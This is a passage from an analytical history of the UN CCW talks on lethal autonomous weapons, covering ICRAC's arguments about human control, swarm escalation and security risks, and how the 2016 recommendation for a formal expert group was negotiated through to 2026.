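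These are reasonable answers to the charge of vagueness, and "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful". The more important disagreement was over when a person must exercise judgement. In the American and Israeli view, careful design, testing and a sound decision to deploy might be enough. Article 36 and ICRAC wanted a person to judge each attack as well. Article 36's *Remarks to session on 'Characteristics of LAWS'* (2015) said that meaningful human control was not a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots treated it as a ban stated in positive terms. Governments that opposed a ban therefore had reason to resist the phrase even if they understood it.

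The Red Cross committee's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) found broad agreement among government experts that humans must retain "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control, but less clarity about what this involved. CNAS, an American think tank, also favoured concentrating on the human role in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). It argued that a ban based on the present state of technology made little sense, but the demand that a person judge each attack did not depend on the technology.

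### One operator and a swarm

On 14 April 2016 Sharkey told delegates that it would be foolhardy to imagine future conflicts as single attacks by single weapons (ICRAC, 2016). He said that armies saw swarms as "force multipliers" because one person could direct many weapons at once. That person might observe the swarm and perhaps control it as a whole, but could not examine individual attacks. Fast aircraft might require decisions within thousandths of a second. Sharkey argued that even people who found the term "meaningful human control" vague would struggle to call this kind of control meaningful.

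Simple arithmetic supports his point. If one operator supervises 50 drones and each finds a possible target once a minute, she has 1.2 seconds for each decision. If the drones wait for her approval, she can do little more than trust the program, and if they don't, she has at most a moment to stop them. Such numbers were realistic. In October 2016 the US Department of Defense demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones.

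But an officer who sends a swarm of ten drones against ten tanks in one column has arguably approved a single attack, much as if he had ordered an artillery salvo. Jai Galliott, an invited expert, went further and told the 2016 meeting that humans could keep meaningful control without taking part in the decision to use lethal force. Sharkey's objection applies best to swarms that spread out, or that keep looking for new targets after the operator has approved the first ones.

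### Two swarms and a false alarm

Sharkey then asked what would happen when two hostile swarms met. Each side would keep its programs secret, because an enemy who knew them could exploit them. He said competition between unknown programs produces unpredictable behaviour, so nobody could guarantee that the swarms would obey humanitarian law, and no weapons review could test for it. He called this "an indisputable fact".

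Suppose two countries, A and B, station armed drones on either side of a border. The drones may not fire first, but they answer every shot they detect with two of their own, half a second later. One of A's sensors registers a flash of sunlight as a shot. A's drones fire 2 shots, B's reply with 4, A's with 8, and the next three volleys are 16, 32 and 64. Three seconds after the flash, the two sides have fired 126 shots. An operator who needs ten seconds to recognise the false alarm would be too late to prevent any of them.

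More generally, let A fire *a* shots for each one it detects, and B fire *b*. Each full exchange multiplies the firing by *a × b*. The fighting dies down if this product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Suppose A is programmed cautiously and fires only one shot for every two it detects, so *a* is 0.5. If *b* is 3, the product is 1.5 and the fighting still grows. A's engineers can test their own rule thoroughly, but they do not know *b*. Real programs would also respond to far more than the number of shots, and might change as they learned.

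Suchman explained another limit on testing, using a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas had drawn in the 1980s about an American missile-defence programme. Simulations can show that software does what its designers specified, but not that the specification suits the conditions in which the software will be used, which include an enemy's secret program.

Sharkey was therefore right that reviewers cannot predict the full course of such an encounter, but they may still be able to guarantee some things about it. If A's drones must stop after ten shots until a person authorises more, and that limit works, A will fire no more than ten shots without that authorisation, whatever B's program does. Unpredictable fighting also does not necessarily break humanitarian law. Two swarms destroying each other over an empty sea might endanger no civilians, though they could still start a war.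 The "indisputable fact" is a strong argument against unrestricted swarms, but Sharkey overstated it when he presented a treaty as the only way to avoid the problem.

Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, both ICRAC members, later developed the argument with real-world evidence in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). The paper describes how two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon in 2011 until a biology textbook cost $23.7 million. It also discusses the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a collapse in American share prices before an automatic suspension halted it. In the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems mistook sunlight on clouds, and training tapes loaded by accident, for nuclear attacks. People had time to check, because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

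These cases show that runaway interactions happen and that a pause can stop them. Stock exchanges can impose a pause on every trader, but no authority can impose one on two hostile armies. Either army could limit its own weapons, as in the example of ten shots, but it might then lose to an enemy that didn't limit its own. Altmann and Sauer doubted that states would agree to restrict encounters between swarms, because doing so would mean giving up too much military capability. They also conceded that this kind of escalation would not arise if only one side had autonomous weapons.

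### The wider danger to security

ICRAC had been warning about these dangers since at least the second meeting, where it gave delegates a leaflet, *LAWS: Ten Problems for Global Security* (2015). Four of the ten problems were proliferation, unpredictable interaction, an accelerating pace of battle and accidental war. Two more were that governments might go to war more readily, and that weapons left to patrol after a conflict could create a "continuous global battlefield". The rest were police use, the oppression of civilians, acquisition by armed groups and vulnerability to cyber-attack. Gubrud summarised the international dangers in his opening statement that week. In the 2016 opening statement (ICRAC, 2016), Altmann put more weight on encounters between opposing fleets, which he said states often overlooked.

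The ten problems do not all count equally against autonomy. Remotely operated drones raise several of them too, including easier resort to war and use by police and armed groups. Altmann and Sauer acknowledged that autonomous weapons may even be less vulnerable to cyber-attack than remotely operated drones, because they need no communications link that an enemy could jam or hijack. The arguments about speed and interaction are more specific to autonomy.

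ICRAC members who spoke as invited experts raised similar concerns. Roff joined a 2015 panel on the military reasons for autonomous weapons. Wareham summarised her presentation together with those of Elizabeth Quintana and Wolfgang Richter, which covered advantages such as wider capabilities, lower costs and better awareness of the battlefield, and disadvantages such as unintended consequences, arms races and more frequent military intervention. In 2016 Roff gave examples of autonomy in the critical functions of existing weapons. Her examples seemed to conflict with the view of many states that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist, although most of those states were using narrower definitions. At that year's security session, Denise Garcia said the weapons would spread, weaken restraint in the use of force and endanger civilians. According to Wareham, she also thought they would jeopardise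 the norms that earlier disarmament treaties had helped to establish.

The evidence on proliferation was mixed. Collin Koh, another expert in 2016, found that autonomous systems for use at sea in the Asia-Pacific were too expensive for most countries. Altmann and Sauer thought cruder weapons would spread easily, because they need no rare materials and their software is easy to copy. They counted ten countries developing armed drones in 2016, up from two in 2001. Both views could be right, Koh's about advanced naval systems and Altmann and Sauer's about small drones.

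Tamburrini had explained in 2015 why this argument did not depend on the legal one. He argued that even if engineers built weapons that complied with humanitarian law, the weapons could still set off an arms race and destabilise relations between states, including nuclear powers. In the border example, every shot might hit a lawful military target and the two countries would still be at war by accident. Altmann and Sauer added that swarms might threaten nuclear submarines or command systems, and that fear of such an attack could increase distrust even if the attack was unlikely to succeed.

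### Benefits, legal duties and the problem of a ban

The United States and Israel thought critics were neglecting the benefits. In 2015 the United States said the weapons could multiply a force's strength, reduce risks to people and perhaps help in peacekeeping. A year later it cited greater precision and fewer civilian casualties, and Israel spoke of military and humanitarian advantages. Tamburrini accepted that some armies might gain an advantage and their soldiers might face less danger, but he held that the global costs of an arms race would largely outweigh these gains. He didn't estimate how likely or large those costs were. But several of the claimed benefits, like several of Arkin's, are possible without autonomy. Greater speed does depend on autonomy, but it also removes the time to correct a false alarm.

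Supporters also dispute that machines make escalation more likely. *Autonomous and automated weapon systems*, published by the Australian defence website The Forge, records their argument that the weapons put fewer military personnel at risk. A government may find it easier to accept the loss of a drone than the death of a pilot. That could restrain leaders who have time to choose their response, but it would not slow two programs that were already firing at each other.

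Existing law also provides some restraint. The UN Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. A rule that doubles every volley would be hard to reconcile with those duties, so a careful government should not adopt it. But after a false alarm, each government might believe that the other had attacked first. ICRAC complained in 2015 that the legal session had left out the law on going to war, and warned that humans might find it hard to stop high-speed attacks once machines had begun them.

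Altmann and Sauer favoured a ban but admitted that it would be hard to verify, because an autonomous weapon might look identical to a remotely controlled one and its owner could change the software within minutes of an inspection. They proposed that weapons carry secure recorders, which they called "glass boxes", to store the data passing between machine and operator. An international body could ask for these records if it suspected a violation. The records could help establish whether a person had controlled an attack, but only after it had happened.

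## How did the informal talks become a formal group, and did ICRAC's demands survive?

### What ICRAC asked for

On the last day of the first meeting, Frank Sauer read a statement for ICRAC asking states to consider an "absolute and preemptive prohibition" on developing, producing and using autonomous weapons. He allowed that "certain purely defensive, automated systems" might be acceptable under a general ban. He also suggested that clear standards for human control could be a basis for verifying that states complied.

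In ICRAC's closing statement a year later, Matthew Bolton called for a ban on all weapons that "lack meaningful human control over all individual attacks" (ICRAC 2015). He did not repeat Sauer's exception for defensive systems, and he asked states to discuss openly how they kept their existing automated defences under human control. The change could matter for a system such as Phalanx, whose owner could claim the exception under Sauer's wording but would have to show under Bolton's that a person controls each interception. That is difficult if the supervisor has only a few seconds to react. Bolton did not say whether ICRAC had dropped the exception, and Jürgen Altmann did not mention it in his opening statement of 2016.

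Sauer said that letting machines decide to use nonlethal force to coerce people threatened democracy and human rights, and Bolton said that delegating violence to a machine violated human dignity "whether lethal or less lethal". On this reasoning, a ban should also cover a robot that decides by itself to fire rubber bullets at demonstrators or at people crossing a border. The CCW's term for the weapons covers only lethal ones. Switzerland thought a ban premature, but in 2016 it asked whether the word "lethal" was necessary. Acheson (2016), in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, reported that Switzerland and Amnesty International wanted any definition to take account of attacks on objects and use by police.

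Bolton also set out a route to the ban. States should begin with an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts, meaning one open to every interested state, and then negotiate a prohibition "either by a CCW Sixth Protocol or other means". "Other means" left room for a treaty outside the CCW, like those on landmines and cluster munitions, if one government blocked a protocol. Bolton considered openness and better weapons reviews crucial but insufficient. He gave a similar answer to Jeroen van den Hoven, an invited expert who had recommended building moral values into the design of weapons, saying that states had to set the rule because engineers work within the rules states set.

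In 2016 Altmann responded to several states' concern that a ban on autonomous weapons might hold back civilian robotics. He told delegates that the ban on blinding lasers had not hampered the lasers in DVD players, and that biotechnology was thriving although biological weapons were illegal. He thought a ban would even encourage innovation, because scientists would know that nobody could turn their work into weapons.

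His comparisons show that a treaty can forbid one use of a technology and leave the rest alone. But neither treaty has an inspection system, so they don't show how strict enforcement would affect civilian companies. The software that guides a delivery drone to an address may be similar to the software that guides an armed drone to a truck, so inspectors looking for weapons software might need to examine civilian software too. The recorders that Altmann and Sauer later proposed would avoid much of this problem, because only weapons would carry them.

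Altmann also cited an open letter from the artificial intelligence community, which he said more than 20,000 scientists had signed. The letter appeared in July 2015, three months after Stuart Russell told ICRAC that the field was still taking a position. Only about 3,000 of the signatories worked in artificial intelligence or robotics, but that was more than ten times as many as had signed ICRAC's petition. Two months after Altmann spoke, Google DeepMind, which had a commercial interest in the technology, backed a ban treaty in testimony to the British Parliament, according to Human Rights Watch.

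### Two renewals, 2014 and 2015

At the CCW's annual meeting on 13 November 2014, Sharkey asked for a Group of Governmental Experts. He said this would be "in keeping with past practice" and urged states to work towards new international rules (ICRAC, 2014). He also wanted any government that promised "appropriate judgement" to explain exactly what it meant.

States agreed instead to hold another informal meeting, again only to discuss autonomous weapons. It would last five days, one more than the first, and Michael Biontino of Germany would chair it.

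At the end of that meeting, in April 2015, Bolton repeated the request for a formal group. Human Rights Watch (2015) made the same request that day. Under its proposed timetable, the group would work through 2016, the Review Conference that December would agree to open negotiations, and states would finish a sixth protocol within one or two years.

In November 2015 the annual meeting again chose informal talks, but under the mandate published by UNODA, the experts "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" for the Fifth Review Conference to consider. Ravinatha Aryasinha of Sri Lanka, who presided, secured agreement to this new power. Diplomats, who previously had only a chair's summary to comment on, now had a text to negotiate and a deadline for finishing it.

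### Four drafts in April 2016

In the opening debate of the third meeting, most of the states that spoke wanted a formal group, and Wareham recorded no objection to one. The states disagreed about its purpose. Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua joined the call for a ban that week, bringing the number of supporters to 14, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council. Mexico added that negotiations need not take place in the CCW. Britain said it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define", and the Netherlands could not support even a moratorium.

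The United States instead proposed, in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (Meier, 2016), that the Review Conference begin work on a non-binding document describing good practice in national weapons reviews. Meier called this an interim step and said it would not endorse the development of autonomous weapons. He also wanted to keep existing weapons out of the talks, including homing torpedoes, remotely piloted aircraft and defensive systems such as Patriot. Bolton, by contrast, had asked for an open discussion of how armies controlled the systems they already had.

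Biontino circulated his first draft on Tuesday 12 April, while NGOs were still making their opening statements. He said all its elements came from the previous year's discussions and those of the day before. Three rounds of private consultations followed, totaling more than four hours. Wareham spoke in the first round and asked states to keep clear language on human control. Biontino issued three versions before states accepted a fourth late on Friday afternoon.

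Four governments made their reservations known just before or during that final agreement:

- **China** was not satisfied with the text but could live with it.
- **India** was willing to live with a reference to weapons reviews if states added the words "in the context of LAWS", meaning lethal autonomous weapons systems. They did.
- **Cuba**, which wanted a ban, supported India's change and accepted the text as a compromise.
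- **Russia** called the recommendations "informal" and said that they would not prejudge the Review Conference. It thought more formal talks premature, because states still disagreed about what they were discussing.

India's five words probably narrowed the American proposal, since Meier had wanted guidance for any weapon that used advanced technology. Russia's reservation was the most serious. Russia did not block the text, but it signalled that it might still oppose a formal group in December. Wareham is the source for what the four delegates said. The UN's speaking log, UNOG's *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), confirms that they spoke in this order, between 17:41 and 17:50, but does not give their words.

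### What each side gained

The agreed text stated that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" an open-ended group to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". The table compares the text with ICRAC's demands.

| ICRAC's demand | What states recommended in April 2016 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A formal, open-ended group | States "may decide to establish" one | Taken up |
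| Talks open to civil society | A type of group that by precedent admits NGOs | Taken up |
| Meaningful human control over each attack | Attention to "views on appropriate human involvement" | Diluted |
| A treaty by "other means" if necessary | CCW talks "while not prejudging discussions in other fora" | Diluted |
| Negotiations on a binding ban | "Possible recommendations on options" | Left out |
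| An exception for purely defensive systems | No exception, only a plan to seek a working definition | Left out |
| Coverage of less-lethal force | Human involvement "with regard to lethal force" | Left out |

Supporters of a ban gained a formal body, which Wareham thought would create an expectation of a concrete result. UN staff would translate its main documents into all the official languages, which would help smaller delegations take part. The proposed agenda went beyond humanitarian law to include ethics, arms races, proliferation to armed groups, cyber operations, and the risk that states would go to war more readily.

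Governments that opposed a ban gave up little. They could support the group without agreeing that new law was necessary, and any recommendation would need their consent. The United States got the reference to weapons reviews it wanted, and addressing Britain's objection about definitions became one of the group's first tasks.

Biontino presented "appropriate human involvement" as a "rapprochement" between "meaningful human control" and the American phrase "appropriate human judgment". It kept the American adjective but replaced "control" and "judgment" with the weaker "involvement". In Sharkey and Brehm's example, an operator who has a few seconds to stop an attack on a truck is involved in it, but she isn't in control and may have no time to exercise judgement. States also affirmed the "critical importance" of *views* on human involvement rather than saying that involvement was essential,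 so a government could accept the wording whatever its own view was.

Acheson, who edited Reaching Critical Will's daily reports, called the mandate unambitious. Just Security (2016), an American law website, noted that the meeting ended with the same four open issues as the first one in 2014: definitions, human control, accountability and weapons reviews. These criticisms of the pace are fair, but under the consensus rule the United States, Russia and Israel would have had to agree to any text that mentioned a binding ban, so the realistic alternative in April was probably a fourth informal meeting.

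### The decision of December 2016

States met from 31 August to 2 September to prepare for the Review Conference. *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* (Roele, 2016) described widespread support for the formal group as the highlight of that meeting. Human Rights Watch also welcomed the plan, but called the word "options" its weakest part. Its delegate said that everyone already knew the options and that "we could put them on paper in an hour or two". He asked for four weeks of work in 2017 so negotiations could begin in 2018.

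The conference then divided its attention among autonomous weapons, incendiary weapons, improvised bombs and the use of explosive weapons in towns, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. On 16 December 2016, in the conference's final document, the members established the group on the terms recommended in April and gave it ten days in 2017. Russia did not block the decision. The ten days were half of what Human Rights Watch had wanted and less than many states had supported in April, when they discussed about six weeks over two years.

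The group met for only five of its ten planned days, on 13–17 November 2017, under Amandeep Singh Gill of India. The UN had cancelled the first week, planned for August, because some members had not paid their contributions. The group affirmed that humanitarian law applied fully to autonomous weapons and recommended ten more days of talks in 2018, but it did not agree on a definition of these weapons or on starting negotiations. Three and a half years after Sauer's statement, ICRAC had the forum it wanted but was no closer to a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

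### How much of this was ICRAC's doing?

The best evidence that diplomats valued ICRAC's members is that the chairs invited them to speak at all three meetings. The invitations show that the chairs wanted to hear from them, but not that delegations changed their minds afterwards. The chairs' reports are also limited as evidence of ICRAC's influence. Biontino based his 2016 report on his daily oral summaries, so it records which subjects came up, and several speakers usually raised the same ones.

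The group's agenda is a better test, because it can be compared with the leaflet of ten problems that ICRAC gave delegates in 2015. Both include proliferation, acquisition by armed groups, cyber risks and easier resort to war. But Human Rights Watch had also asked the group to consider proliferation, arms races and global instability. Wareham's list of agreed topics does not include ICRAC's most distinctive concern, the unpredictable interaction of opposing fleets, except perhaps under the general heading of security and stability.

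India came closest to taking up that concern. Altmann raised encounters between opposing fleets on Tuesday 12 April. On Thursday morning India's delegate asked the meeting to consider conflicts between evenly matched opponents, and on Friday spoke of a "high predisposition towards escalation" if both sides had autonomous weapons. India may have been responding to Altmann and Sharkey, but it also had a nuclear-armed rival on its border and so had its own reason to worry about escalation.

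The timing of the drafts suggests that ICRAC did not have a large role in the final wording. Biontino had already written his first draft when Altmann spoke, though he may have used ICRAC's statements from 2015. The later changes came in private consultations with no public record. Wareham's only known request there concerned human control, on which the final text was weakest.

The University of Sheffield's *Shaping international policy and public debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, the sequel to the earlier case study of Sharkey's influence, makes much larger claims. It credits the 2013 decision to hold talks largely to his campaigning and to two reports by UN special rapporteurs, for which it says he supplied key evidence. It leaves out France's part in proposing the talks. It also cites confidential statements from two chairs, one of whom led the 2015 and 2016 meetings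 and so must be Biontino. According to the study, one of the chairs (it doesn't say which) called Sharkey's contribution factual and "very much appreciated", and said it informed the discussion of meaningful human control.

That testimonial is useful evidence that Sharkey was heard, although a chair asked to support a colleague's case study is unlikely to be critical. The university's claim that a 2018 report by Sharkey led states to include meaningful human control in their draft guiding principles is less reliable. The principles they endorsed in 2019 refer to human responsibility and "human-machine interaction", but do not use the phrase "meaningful human control".

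Several others pushed in the same direction. Article 36 had named the idea of meaningful human control, and its *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016) also called for a formal group that would work towards a binding instrument. Heyns had brought the subject to governments, the Red Cross committee held its own expert meetings in 2014 and 2016, and France and Germany supplied the chairs. Habit may have mattered as much as any of them, since CCW members had used Groups of Governmental Experts for about two decades, on landmines, explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions. Once states wanted to continue, a formal group was the obvious next step. ICRAC probably helped to keep the technical and security arguments in front of delegates, but there is no good evidence that the 2016 outcome would have been different without it.

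### The position in late 2026

The formal group was still meeting ten years later. Its mandate since 2023 had been to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and by September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of its text (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules at the Seventh Review Conference that November, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). On 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), but left open whether it would be legally binding.
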